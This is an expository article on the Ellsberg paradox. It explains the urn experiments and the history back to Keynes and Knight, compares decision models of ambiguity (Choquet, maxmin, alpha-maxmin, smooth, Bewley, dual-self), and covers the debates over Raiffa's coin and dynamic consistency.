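# The Ellsberg paradox: is ambiguity uncertainty within one person or disagreement between people?

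## The Ellsberg urns and two ways to read an unknown probability

In decision theory, the Ellsberg paradox is a pattern of choices in which people prefer betting on events whose probabilities they know to betting on events whose probabilities they don't know, in a way that no single set of probabilities can explain. The economist Daniel Ellsberg published it in 1961 as a challenge to the leading theory of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will happen. Economists call this uncertainty *risk* when the chooser knows the probabilities, as with a spin of a roulette wheel, and *ambiguity* when the chooser doesn't, as with the performance of a new president, one of Ellsberg's own examples.

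### The two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The unknown urn also holds only red and black balls, but the player doesn't know how many are red, and the number could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The player bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if it is that colour and nothing otherwise.

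Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. But when they can choose which urn to bet on, most choose the known urn for a bet on red and again for a bet on black. A small minority prefers the unknown urn both times, and some people are indifferent throughout.

This is a paradox because it conflicts with subjective expected utility, the theory that the statistician Leonard J. Savage put into standard form in 1954. A person who follows the theory gives each outcome a utility and each event a probability, then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The probabilities are the person's own, so they need not come from recorded frequencies, and two sensible people may hold different ones. An observer can infer something about them from the person's choices between bets. If winning $100 has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, the expected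 utility of a $100 bet on red equals the player's probability of red. A player who prefers one of two bets with the same prize must therefore think its winning colour is more likely.

Now write *r* for the player's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, which makes the probability of black 1 − *r*. The usual choices imply:

- known urn preferred for red: *r* < 1/2
- known urn preferred for black: 1 − *r* < 1/2

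The left-hand sides add up to 1 and the right-hand sides also add up to 1, so the two lines together claim that 1 is less than 1. The player would need two probabilities that are each below one half and yet sum to 1. (The minority has the mirror-image problem, with two probabilities above one half.)

Some simple explanations fail. Dislike of risk can't explain the preference for the known urn, because every bet has the same two outcomes and only the chance of winning can matter. Suspicion doesn't obviously explain it either, because a player who thinks the experimenter has kept red balls out of the unknown urn should be happy to bet on black from it. Suspicion could explain it if the player fears that the contents will change to suit whichever bet is on the table, but then there is no single *r*. Nor are people just breaking a tie. Ellsberg noted that many still bet on red from the known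 urn when it held 49 red balls and 51 black, giving up a little to avoid the unknown urn. When he let people see a small sample from the unknown urn, either one red ball and one black or two of each, they would pay somewhat more to draw from it, but still much less than they would pay for the known urn.

### Three colours and the sure-thing principle

Ellsberg's other problem uses one urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The player chooses between the top two bets in the table, then separately between the bottom two.

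| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

People very often prefer "red" to "black", and then "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The first choice implies that the probability of black is below 1/3, while the second implies that it is above 1/3.

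This version is the more famous of the two because it isolates the assumption that fails. That assumption is the *sure-thing principle*, one of the postulates about preferences on which Savage built his theory. It says that a choice between two options should not depend on what they pay in cases where both pay the same. If yellow comes up, the two bets in a pair pay the same, so yellow gives no reason to favour either. If yellow does not come up, both pairs offer the same choice, red against black. Changing the yellow column from $0 to $100 should therefore not change the preference. Savage wrote that, with one possible exception, he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance". In the two-urn problem, it is harder to tell which assumption fails, since the choices there could also violate the assumption that a person can rank all the options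 consistently.

The table also shows a possible reason people break the principle. Putting a prize on yellow gives the "black" bet, whose odds were unclear, a known 2/3 chance of winning, and makes the known odds of the "red" bet unclear. The yellow column therefore matters to anyone who cares about knowing the odds, even though it is the same for both bets.

In the same issue of the journal, the statistician Howard Raiffa challenged the idea that people *should* care. In his example, a fair coin decides which bet you get. Under plan A, heads gives you the "red" bet and tails the "black or yellow" bet. Under plan B, heads gives you "black" and tails "red or yellow". Someone with the usual preferences likes plan A better however the coin lands. But plan A wins with probability ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1/2, and if *b* is the proportion of black balls, plan B wins with probability ½*b* + ½(1 − *b*),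 which is also 1/2 for every possible *b*. The person seems to have a firm preference between two identical even chances. Ellsberg answered in his 1962 doctoral thesis that the coin changes the problem. His answer has some merit, because the uncertainties in plan B's two bets cancel out when the coin combines them, while each bet alone remains unclear. But it does not fully explain why a preference that holds for both heads and tails should vanish before the toss.

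### Keynes, Knight and Ellsberg

The two-urn comparison was forty years old by then. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes compared an urn with equal numbers of black and white balls to one in which the proportion is unknown and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is 1/2 in both cases, but the cases differ in what he called the *weight* of the argument, the amount of relevant evidence behind the number. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes found it "highly perplexing" whether a person choosing between two equal probabilities should prefer the one with more evidence behind it, though later in the book he leaned cautiously towards yes.

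In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty", a distinction that still carries his name. He was concerned with business, where a decision to enlarge a factory is too unlike other decisions for anyone to compile statistics on it. Yet he thought the distinction made no difference to conduct in a single isolated case. Like Ellsberg, he used an urn as an example. One man knows only that it contains red and black balls, while another knows that there are three red for every black. Knight wrote that if the first man has to bet, he must act as though the chances were equal. But a few pages later he insisted that action depends as much on a person's confidence in an opinion as on the opinion itself, which suggests that the distinction does affect conduct.

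Ellsberg had been asking people about his own urns for some time before he came across Knight's, and he reported that their answers flatly contradicted Knight's guess about the first man. He made plain that his evidence was informal. He posed thought experiments with imaginary prizes and gathered responses "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", mostly from economists and statisticians at seminars where he presented the work. He gave no counts. Some respondents, including Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, kept to Savage's postulates. Others broke them cheerfully, while Raiffa tended to break them and feel guilty about it. Savage himself was among those who broke them and, on reflection, wanted to keep doing so, at least when Ellsberg last tested him.

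Ellsberg's method was reasonable for his purpose. Savage had defended his postulates as rules that a thoughtful person would want to follow, so a few thoughtful people who understood the rules and still declined to follow them were a real counterexample. But seminar conversations are very weak evidence of how common or how strong the pattern is. Ellsberg called for controlled experiments and pointed to one by John Chipman, who had used boxes of broken matches instead of urns and found much the same thing.

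Ellsberg argued that people respond to the quality of their information as well as to the odds it suggests. Someone can consider all the evidence, arrive at a best estimate of one half, and still be unsure how reliable it is. They cannot confidently rule out some other probabilities, and the less confident they are in their estimate, the more weight they give to the least favorable of these. Ellsberg called this conservatism rather than pessimism, because the person takes the worst case into account without expecting it.

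In *Ellsberg meets Keynes at an urn*, Chew, Miao and Zhong (2023) trace two distinct explanations to Keynes and Ellsberg. In the explanation from Keynes, a person assigns a probability of 1/2 to each urn but prefers betting on one source of uncertainty to betting on another. In the one from Ellsberg, the person considers many possible probabilities for the unknown urn and gives more weight to the unfavourable ones. The two explanations differ mathematically, but both locate the cause within a single person.

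### One head or many

Ellsberg's signs of an ambiguous situation included scanty information, unreliable information, and cases where "expressed expectations of different individuals differ widely". He took disagreement between people as a clue that each of them probably had little basis for an estimate. But the ambiguity could also be nothing more than the disagreement itself. Suppose the chance of some event lies "somewhere between 30% and 70%". That may equally describe one person who cannot narrow it down any further or a hundred people who each have an exact figure in mind, some 30%, some 70% and the rest in between.

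On the *single-agent view*, ambiguity is part of one person's belief, which a single probability cannot capture. On the *population view*, each person has one exact probability, and these probabilities vary from person to person. The same interval can represent both, so the two views are easy to confuse.

As the arithmetic above shows, a person who is sure that the chance of red is exactly 40% will avoid the unknown urn when betting on red and choose it when betting on black. If everyone is sure of some exact probability, nobody will prefer the known urn for both colours, however much they disagree with each other. Outside the laboratory, an observer seldom sees both choices from the same person. The observer more often sees a market price, a committee's decision or a panel's forecasts, and it is much harder to tell from these whether a spread of probabilities reflects uncertainty within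 each person or disagreement between people.

People can differ in three ways: in *belief*, their best estimate of the chance; in *perceived ambiguity*, how wide a range of chances they think possible; and in *ambiguity attitude*, how much they dislike or like the ambiguity they perceive. Knight had already described something close to the last two. He observed that people vary in how confident they feel in their judgments and, separately, in their taste for acting without that confidence. Some "want to be sure", while others seem to enjoy taking chances.

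Choices can easily blur the three. Take three invented players, and ask each what known chance of winning would be exactly as good as a bet on the unknown urn. (This figure is called the *matching probability*.)

| Player | Chance of red, in the player's mind | How the player values a bet | Match for red | Match for black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | exactly 40% | by that figure | 40% | 60% |
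| Ben | 30% to 70%, best estimate 50% | halfway between best estimate and worst case | 40% | 40% |
| Clara | 40% to 60%, best estimate 50% | by the worst case alone | 40% | 40% |

All three players give the same answer about red. Asking about black as well distinguishes Anna, because her two answers sum to 100%, as they must for anyone with one exact probability. Ben and Clara still give the same answers, even though Ben perceives more ambiguity than Clara and minds it less, so telling them apart would take further questions.

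The table also shows why variety among people is weak evidence for the population view. In a group made up only of people like Ben and Clara, each with a different range and a different attitude toward it, matching probabilities for red would vary widely. A pollster might report a lot of disagreement, although nobody in the group held an exact probability. Chew and colleagues asked more than 2,000 undergraduates in Singapore to value bets on decks of red and black cards, and found that about a quarter valued the ambiguous bets and the even-chance bet equally while the rest did not. Single-agent models allow for this variation because both the range and the attitude can differ from one person to the next. The population view is the narrower claim that each person's own answers fit together the way Anna's do, and testing it takes at least two answers from the same person.

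## Models in which one person's belief is ambiguous

Ben and Clara each had a range of chances in mind and some rule for turning that range into the value of a bet. Since the late 1980s economists have worked out several such rules, each with a formula and a list of the assumptions about preferences behind it. They are easiest to compare on one example. An agent wins 100 by correctly naming the colour of a ball from the unknown urn, and thinks that the urn holds 30, 50 or 70 red balls out of 100. Utility is linear, so when the odds are known the agent cares only about average winnings and values the same bet on the known urn at 50.

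### Why a second-order belief changes nothing

The obvious way to model ambiguity within one person is with a *second-order belief*, a probability distribution over which probability is right. Suppose the agent gives each of the three compositions a chance of one third. The overall chance of red is then (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5, the overall chance of black is also 0.5, and a bet on either colour is worth 50. An agent who averages like this is indifferent between the urns, and would still be indifferent if the urn held either 1 red ball or 99 and the agent thought the two equally likely.

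It feels as though the spread must at least make the bet riskier. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows that it doesn't. Let *P* be the uncertain chance of winning, with average μ, and let *Y* be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The variance of *Y* has two parts, the average variance within each possible urn and the variance of the chance across urns:

Var(*Y*) = E[*P*(1 − *P*)] + Var(*P*) = (μ − E[*P*²]) + (E[*P*²] − μ²) = μ(1 − μ)

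The E[*P*²] terms cancel, so the total variance depends only on the average chance. In the example, the variance within an urn is 0.21 for the two lopsided compositions and 0.25 for the even one, for an average of 0.2233. Adding the variance across urns, 0.0267, gives 0.25, the same as for the known urn. Draws from a lopsided urn are more predictable than draws from an even one, and this exactly offsets the uncertainty about which composition the urn has.

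If the two bets have equal average payoffs, an agent with any form of risk aversion, not just an aversion to variance, is indifferent between them. Both bets have the same two possible payoffs, so equal averages imply equal chances of winning and therefore the same distribution of payoffs.

Whelan reports that the result tends to surprise people, and suspects that they are carrying over an intuition from continuous quantities, where uncertainty about the mean does add variance. If a normally distributed quantity has variance 0.1 and its mean could equally well be 0.2 or 0.8, the overall variance rises to 0.19. Whelan speculates, without data, that some of what experimenters count as ambiguity aversion may be a mistake about risk. The intuition also has some basis in repeated betting. If the agent bets 100 on red twice, with the first ball returned to the urn, wins from the unknown urn tend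 to come together because a red-heavy urn helps both bets. The variance of the total is about 5,533 for the unknown urn and 5,000 for the known one. Someone who expects to repeat the bet therefore has an ordinary reason to dislike the unknown urn, but that reason doesn't apply to Ellsberg's player, who draws only one ball.

### Which assumption has to go

A model that permits Ellsberg's choices must give up part of expected utility. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, compare most of the models in a common framework, where an option (an *act*) pays out a lottery ticket with known odds in each state of the world. Two acts can then be mixed state by state. For example, a half-and-half mixture of the red bet and the black bet gives the agent a ticket with an even chance of winning 100, whichever colour comes up.

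Under the *Independence axiom*, if one act is better than another, it stays better when the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with any other act. A mixture of two equally good acts is therefore exactly as good as either. The red bet and the black bet are equally good, and mixing them equally gives an even chance of 100, which is what the known urn offers. So an agent who obeys Independence cannot prefer the known urn. Most of the models apply Independence to only some mixtures. Bewley's model applies it to all mixtures and drops a different assumption.

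### Probabilities that do not add up

David Schmeidler's *Choquet expected utility*, published in 1989, replaces the probability distribution with a *capacity*, written *v*. A capacity gives the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1, and never gives a larger event less than a smaller one inside it. But the values of two events that can't both happen need not add up to the value of "one or the other". The agent might have *v*(red) = *v*(black) = 0.3 and *v*(red or black) = 1. The remaining 0.4 is assigned to "red or black" but to neither colour alone.

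Multiplying each payoff by its capacity and adding up would be a disaster. Machina and Siniscalchi give the case of three states with a capacity of ½ each. Payoffs of 7, 8 and 9 would come to 12, which is more than a sure 10, although the sure 10 is better in every state. Schmeidler used a method of the mathematician Gustave Choquet instead. Rank the outcomes from best to worst, and weight each one by the capacity of getting *at least* that much, minus the capacity of getting more. The weights then always sum to 1. If an act pays *x* when event *E* happens and a smaller amount *y* when it doesn't, its value is

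*V* = *v*(*E*)·*x* + (1 − *v*(*E*))·*y*

The bet on red is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, and so is the bet on black. Black has a weight of 0.7 in the bet on red, where it loses, and 0.3 in the bet on black, where it wins. An ordinary probability would give black the same weight in both bets.

Schmeidler's relaxed axiom, *comonotonic independence*, requires Independence only for acts that are comonotonic. Two acts are comonotonic if there are no two states *s* and *t* such that one act has a better outcome in *s* than in *t* and the other has a better outcome in *t* than in *s*. Such acts cannot hedge each other. The red bet has a better outcome on red than on black, and the black bet has the reverse, so mixing them may change their appeal. Mixing could make them less appealing to someone who likes ambiguity, for example someone whose capacity is 0.6 for each colour. The agent likes hedging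 in general only if the capacity is *convex*, meaning that *v*(*E* or *F*) + *v*(*E* and *F*) is at least *v*(*E*) + *v*(*F*) for every two events.

### The worst case, and a blend of worst and best

Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility* in the same year. The agent has a set *C* of probability distributions (a *set of priors*) and values each act by the least favourable of them:

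*V*(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]

Here *u* is utility and E*ₚ* is the average under *p*. Maxmin values the bet on red at 30, because the worst case is 30 red balls, and the bet on black at 30, because the worst case is 70 red balls. These worst cases are incompatible, but the agent never has to decide which is true. The shift between worst cases is more obvious in the three-colour urn. If every split of the 60 unknown balls is possible, the agent values a bet on black as though none of them were black, and a bet on "red or yellow" as though all of them were. The values, as fractions of the prize, are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow", which reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. They also make "red or yellow" no better than "red", even though it wins on an extra colour. This oddity comes from including every possible split, and a narrower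 set can give the same choices without it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened Independence to *certainty independence*, under which mixing two acts with the same sure thing never changes their order, because a sure thing provides no hedge. They then added *uncertainty aversion*, under which any mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. When a Choquet agent's capacity is convex, the two models coincide, and *C* contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least its capacity. If the capacity of each colour is 0.3, *C* contains every distribution in which the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.7.

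Ellsberg's mix of best estimate and worst case is a special case of maxmin, because both parts can be combined into a single, smaller set of priors. Ben, who gave them equal weight, is therefore equivalent to a maxmin agent with a range of 40% to 60%, which is Clara's range. They would agree about every bet on the colour of this ball, at any stakes, so only a question about something else, such as what contents each of them thinks possible, could distinguish them.

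*Alpha-maxmin* blends the worst case with the best:

*V*(*f*) = α · min E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + (1 − α) · max E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]

With α = 0.6, the bet on red is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46, and the bet on black is worth the same. As with Ben, the agent's choices don't separate ambiguity attitude from perceived ambiguity, so we can't simply treat α as the first and the set as the second. An alpha-maxmin agent with α = 0.6 and a range of 0.3 to 0.7 chooses between bets on this ball exactly as a pure maxmin agent with a range of 0.46 to 0.54 would. Machina and Siniscalchi report a similar case for the three-colour urn, where α = 2/3 with all splits possible matches α = 1 with the chance of black at 2/9 or more.

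Alpha-maxmin keeps certainty independence and drops uncertainty aversion. Many other rules also fit those assumptions, and for years theorists had no general account of which preferences lead to alpha-maxmin. A 2004 attempt turned out to work only when α is 0 or 1. In 2022, Mira Frick and co-authors characterised the rule by deriving it from two preference rankings within one agent, an incomplete one and a complete one that extends it.

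### A curve over the averages

The *smooth model* brings the second-order belief back. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, have the agent work out the expected utility of an act under each possible probability, pass each result through an increasing function φ, and only then average:

*V*(*f*) = Σ *m*(*p*) · φ(E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)])

where *m*(*p*) is the agent's second-order probability for *p*. If φ is a straight line, the bet on red is worth 50 and nothing has changed. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as it rises, bad compositions hurt more than good ones help. With φ the square root and equal weights, the average is (√30 + √50 + √70)/3 ≈ 6.97. Squaring this to get back to the original scale gives about 48.6, and the calculation for black has the same three numbers in it.

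So this agent would give up 1.4 to switch urns, whereas the maxmin agent would give up 20. The gap comes from the choice of φ. With φ(*x*) = −*e*^(−*ax*), the value is 39.6 when *a* is 0.1 and 31.1 when *a* is 1, so if φ is concave enough, the smooth model's value is close to the worst case.

This model drops the *reduction of compound lotteries*, the rule that a chance of a chance is worth the same as the single chance found by multiplying the two. Uzi Segal had already dropped it in a two-stage model of 1987, arguing that people regard the imaginary stage (which urn is this?) and the real stage (which ball?) as clearly distinct. The model appeals to applied economists because *m* describes the ambiguity in the agent's beliefs and φ describes the agent's taste for it, so they can vary one while holding the other fixed. The drawback is that an agent who could not assign a single probability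 to red must now assign an exact probability to every possible composition of the urn.

### Declining to rank

Truman Bewley's model, first circulated in 1986, keeps Independence and gives up completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options. The agent prefers *f* to *g* only if

E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] > E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)] for every *p* in *C*

The agent prefers one bet to another only if it is better under all the probabilities. This rule would suit a committee that acts only when it is unanimous. A bet on red from the unknown urn is worth 30, 50 or 70, depending on the composition, and a bet on red from the known urn is worth 50. The unknown urn is worse under one composition and better under another, so the agent can't rank the two bets. The same is true of bets on black. The agent could rank the bets only if the known urn's chance of winning fell below 30% or rose above 70%.

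Bewley's rule allows Ellsberg's choices but doesn't predict them, because an agent who can't rank two urns might equally well take the unknown one both times. Bewley added an assumption of inertia, that people keep what they have unless an alternative is better under every prior in their set. Another option is to complete the ranking by assuming caution, so that the agent takes a sure thing unless a bet clearly beats it. Gilboa and co-authors showed in 2010 that this leads from Bewley's rule to maxmin with the same set of priors. A maxmin agent can therefore be someone who can't rank the urns but still has to choose.

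Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Unanimity of two selves in decision making*, require less agreement than Bewley does. Their agent prefers *f* to *g* when *f* has both a better worst case and a better best case. If the prize on black rises to 110 and the prize on red stays at 100, the black bet is worth between 33 and 77 and the red bet between 30 and 70, so this agent prefers black. Bewley's agent still can't rank the two bets, because with 70 red balls in the urn the red bet is worth 70 and the black bet only 33. When Bardier and colleagues extend their ranking to every pair of bets, they arrive at alpha-maxmin under some further conditions.

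### Optimism against Pessimism

The newest of the main models treats the choice of a probability as a game inside the agent. In the *dual-self* model of Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, the agent has a collection of sets of priors. A player named Optimism moves first and picks a set from the collection, trying to make the act look as good as possible. A player named Pessimism then picks one probability from that set, trying to make it look as bad as possible:

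*V*(*f*) = max over sets *P* of [ min over *p* in *P* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] ]

The model reduces to maxmin if the collection contains only one set, because Optimism then has no choice to make. If every set contains only one probability, Pessimism has no choice, and the agent always uses the best case.

Alpha-maxmin is also a game of this kind. With α = 0.6 and a range of 0.3 to 0.7, Optimism names a chance of red in the range, which determines the set Pessimism chooses from. Each chance in that set is 0.4 times Optimism's number plus 0.6 times a number in the range that Pessimism names. For a bet on red, Optimism names 0.7, so Pessimism's set runs from 0.46 to 0.70. Pessimism chooses 0.46, and the bet is worth 46. For a bet on black, Optimism names 0.3, so Pessimism's set runs from 0.30 to 0.54. Pessimism chooses 0.54, which gives black a chance of 0.46, and the bet is again worth 46.

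Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that the dual-self formula describes exactly the preferences that satisfy all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except possibly uncertainty aversion. The agent may like ambiguity, dislike it, or like it in some choices and dislike it in others. The more the sets overlap, the more power Pessimism has, because it can choose a probability that lies in all of them whichever set Optimism picks.

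This helps with a variant that Ellsberg also considered, an urn with balls of up to ten colours in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a known 50% chance to a bet on five of the colours, yet prefer a bet on a single colour to a known 10% chance. Alpha-maxmin can produce both preferences, but maxmin can't produce the second if the agent treats the colours alike. If α is 0.6 and the agent rules out no composition, both colour bets are worth 40, compared with 50 for the known 50% chance and 10 for the known 10% chance. In the game, Optimism can always secure a chance of at least 0.4 for one favourite colour. The sets that do this for any two colours share a probability distribution, because 0.4 + 0.4 is less than 1, but the sets for three colours don't, because the total would be 1.2.

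Alpha-maxmin cannot describe a person whose attitude to ambiguity depends on the source of the uncertainty. It makes the agent averse to ambiguity about every event if α is above ½, and fond of it about every event if α is below ½. The general dual-self model can describe an investor who avoids foreign shares because the odds are unclear but happily buys domestic shares on equally unclear odds. However, the dual-self model rules out less because it allows nearly any pattern of attitudes to ambiguity, and an economist who wants to estimate it has to recover a whole collection of sets.

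Here are all the models on the original bet.

| Model | What happens to the axioms | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even average over the three compositions | Independence holds | 50 | 50 |
| Choquet, capacity 0.3 for each colour | Independence only for acts that cannot hedge each other | 30 | 30 |
| Maxmin | Independence only for mixtures with a sure thing; hedging never hurts | 30 | 30 |
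| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.6 | Independence only for mixtures with a sure thing | 46 | 46 |
| Smooth, square root | No multiplying out of the two stages | about 48.6 | about 48.6 |
| Bewley | Independence holds; completeness goes | no ranking against 50 | no ranking against 50 |
| Dual-self, with the sets above | Independence only for mixtures with a sure thing | 46 | 46 |

Every row except the even average and Bewley's rule has both colours below 50, which is impossible for Anna because she has one exact probability. Experiments can test how well each row fits what people do. There is a separate, old argument about whether a sensible person could follow any of these rules.

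### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa's coin, which made two plans for the three-colour urn identical, is even more awkward for maxmin with two urns. Suppose the player tosses a fair coin and bets on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. The chance of winning is again one half, whatever the urn contains, so anyone with a coin can get the same odds from the unknown urn as from the known one. This makes it hard to explain why a maxmin agent would pay up to 20 to switch urns.

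Whether the agent sees any value in the coin depends on where the coin enters the formula. Suppose the agent thinks colour by colour. If the ball is red, the coin gives an even chance of having bet on red, and likewise for black, so the plan is worth 50 in every state and its worst case is 50. Now suppose the agent thinks toss by toss. Heads leaves a bet on red, worth 30, and tails leaves a bet on black, also worth 30, so the plan as a whole is worth 30. With *p* for the chance of red, the two calculations are:

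- min over *p* of [½ · 100*p* + ½ · 100(1 − *p*)] = 50
- ½ · min over *p* of [100*p*] + ½ · min over *p* of [100(1 − *p*)] = 30

In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) make the choice between the two calculations depend on when the player tosses the coin. If the player tosses it after the draw, while the ball is still hidden, the toss evens out the payoffs across colours and so provides a hedge. If the player tosses it before the draw, the player is left holding one ambiguous bet or the other. On this account, Raiffa is right only about a toss made after the draw.

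Akita and Nakamura go further and argue that an early toss can do harm. Suppose somebody who knows neither city's weather can bet that Athens will reach 20°C or that Beijing will. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets removes no ambiguity and makes two unfamiliar temperatures matter instead of one. In their model, the agent can narrow the set of priors through mental effort, and narrowing it for one city takes less effort than for two. The same effort explains a pattern that Mark Machina described in 2009 and most earlier models rule out. An urn has 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or purple. One bet pays 100 on red, 100 on blue, 200 on green and nothing on purple, so only the split between green and purple matters. Another pays 100 on red, 200 on blue, 100 on green and nothing on purple, so both splits matter. It seems natural to prefer the first bet, but a maxmin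 agent with the same range for each split values the two equally.

The appeal to timing is a coherent defence against Raiffa, but not a very persuasive one. The coin and the ball are independent, so the chance of winning is one half whether the coin is tossed before or after the ball is drawn. Someone who values the late toss at 50 and the early toss at 30 is responding to something other than the odds.

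In a 1963 reply, K. R. W. Brewer pointed out that the coin works only if the player can bet on either side. Ellsberg's player can, but a patient considering a new drug can't bet against it and profit if it fails. Most ambiguous decisions look more like the patient's. William Fellner, who largely defended people's right to make Ellsberg's choices, had asked in 1961 whether people would gradually stop making them as they got used to the uncertainty.

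An agent who does value the toss may be open to exploitation. Suppose the plan to toss was worth 50, the coin lands heads, and the agent is left with a bet on red worth 30. The agent would then seem willing to pay a little to toss again, and to keep doing so forever. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent who avoids this by remembering the bet that the coin might have assigned and still counting it as part of the hedge after the toss. The post compares this agent to Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children. She strictly prefers to toss a coin for the treat, but once the coin has landed she strictly prefers to give it to the winner, so she won't pay to toss again. But it follows that two agents with the same bet, the same urn and the same information may value the bet differently because one of them once tossed a coin.

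### Learning something and changing one's mind

The best-known attack on these models concerns dependence on what might have happened. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a draft of a critique that appeared in 2009, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) accept that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable when a person makes them only once. They object to what happens when the person learns something partway through.

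An agent bets on a ball drawn from the three-colour urn, where every split of black and yellow is possible (Al-Najjar and Weinstein use other colours for the same roles). The prize is 10. Yellow always wins, and the agent must also pick red or black as a winning colour. A maxmin agent plans to pick black, because "black or yellow" has a known 2/3 chance and is worth 6.67, against 3.33 for "red or yellow". Before picking, the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule. The chance of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. At worst, red is worth 3.33 and black is worth nothing, so the agent abandons the plan and picks red.

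The agent might not foresee this. Someone can then offer the agent either the "red or yellow" bet for free or the version with the later pick for a small fee. The agent pays the fee, planning to bet on black, but then switches to red and ends up with the "red or yellow" bet minus the fee. This is worse than taking the free bet, whatever the colour of the ball.

An agent who does foresee the switch can prevent it by avoiding the news. If free to pick either now or after hearing about yellow, the agent will pick now, and would even pay not to hear. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refused to look at free data should be embarrassed.

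Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed holding the agent to the plan by discarding, before each update, whichever priors would cause a switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer with an example about sunk costs. Yellow now pays 10 if the agent first spends 3, and nothing otherwise. Spending the money and planning on black is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67, which beats not spending and planning on red, at 3.33. If the cost were 4, the agent would keep the money and plan on red. Either way, once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the agent faces the same choice between red and black, but picks black after spending the money and red after keeping it. To follow the plan in each case, the agent has to believe that the chance of black is between 1/3 and 2/3 after spending the money, and between 0 and 2/3 after keeping it, despite having learned the same thing about the urn.

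Another response is to allow only sequences of news in which no switch can occur. In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider worked out the condition that rules out a switch under maxmin. In this example, it holds if the agent learns whether the ball is red, but fails if the agent learns whether it is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that learning whether a ball is yellow is not unusual, and that a theory of rational choice ought to cover it.

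They conclude that sets of priors and capacities are not beliefs in the economist's sense. Such a belief changes when the facts change, whereas sets of priors and capacities either change for other reasons or lead the agent to expect to reverse her plan. They direct this argument at every model that has a complete ranking and allows Ellsberg's choices, and they explicitly exclude Bewley's model. The argument doesn't apply to Anna either, because she has exact probabilities and updates by Bayes' rule, so the plan that looks best to her beforehand still looks best when the news arrives.

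### The published replies

The journal printed several replies alongside Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique. In one of them, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi (2009) accepts the mathematics, which specialists already knew. The sure-thing principle is equivalent to the combination of *consequentialism*, which means that a choice depends only on what can still happen, and *dynamic consistency*, which means that the agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start. Anybody who violates the sure-thing principle must therefore relax at least one of these properties. A theorist can have only two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in modelling ambiguity. Siniscalchi sees no principle of rationality that settles which one to give up, and thinks the embarrassment reflects Al-Najjar and Weinstein's own tastes.

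Siniscalchi argues that an agent who refuses free information gives it up in exchange for commitment. An agent who waits for the news will pick with more information, but also with changed preferences. If the agent could bind the later pick in advance, information could never hurt, because the agent could plan to ignore it. In the yellow-ball example, the news is useless even to an agent who can commit, because picking now leads to the same payoffs. Siniscalchi changes the example so that the news has value, and finds that the lack of commitment exactly cancels that value. Siniscalchi also reports a richer case in which some of the value survives.

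This shows that the agent isn't confused, but Anna still has an advantage. Her later self does what her earlier self wanted, so she never has to trade information away. Siniscalchi asks theorists to consider only preferences that a person has already thought over and decided to keep. But this assumes away Al-Najjar and Weinstein's claim that people who thought these preferences over would not keep them. To settle that, researchers would need to show people the reversal and see what they do, and Siniscalchi ends by calling for evidence of this kind.

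Siniscalchi shares some of the critics' unease about Hanany and Klibanoff's rule and gives his own example against it. A third of the balls in an urn are red, at most a third are black, and the rest are yellow. The agent learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow and bets 1 on red or black. If yellow would have paid 1, the rule discards every prior except the one that makes all three colours equally likely, and the agent sees no ambiguity. If yellow would have paid 0, the rule keeps every prior, and the agent sees a lot of ambiguity. The information about the urn is the same in both cases. If ambiguity is about the quality of a person's information, as Ellsberg thought, it shouldn't depend on a prize that the person can no longer win.

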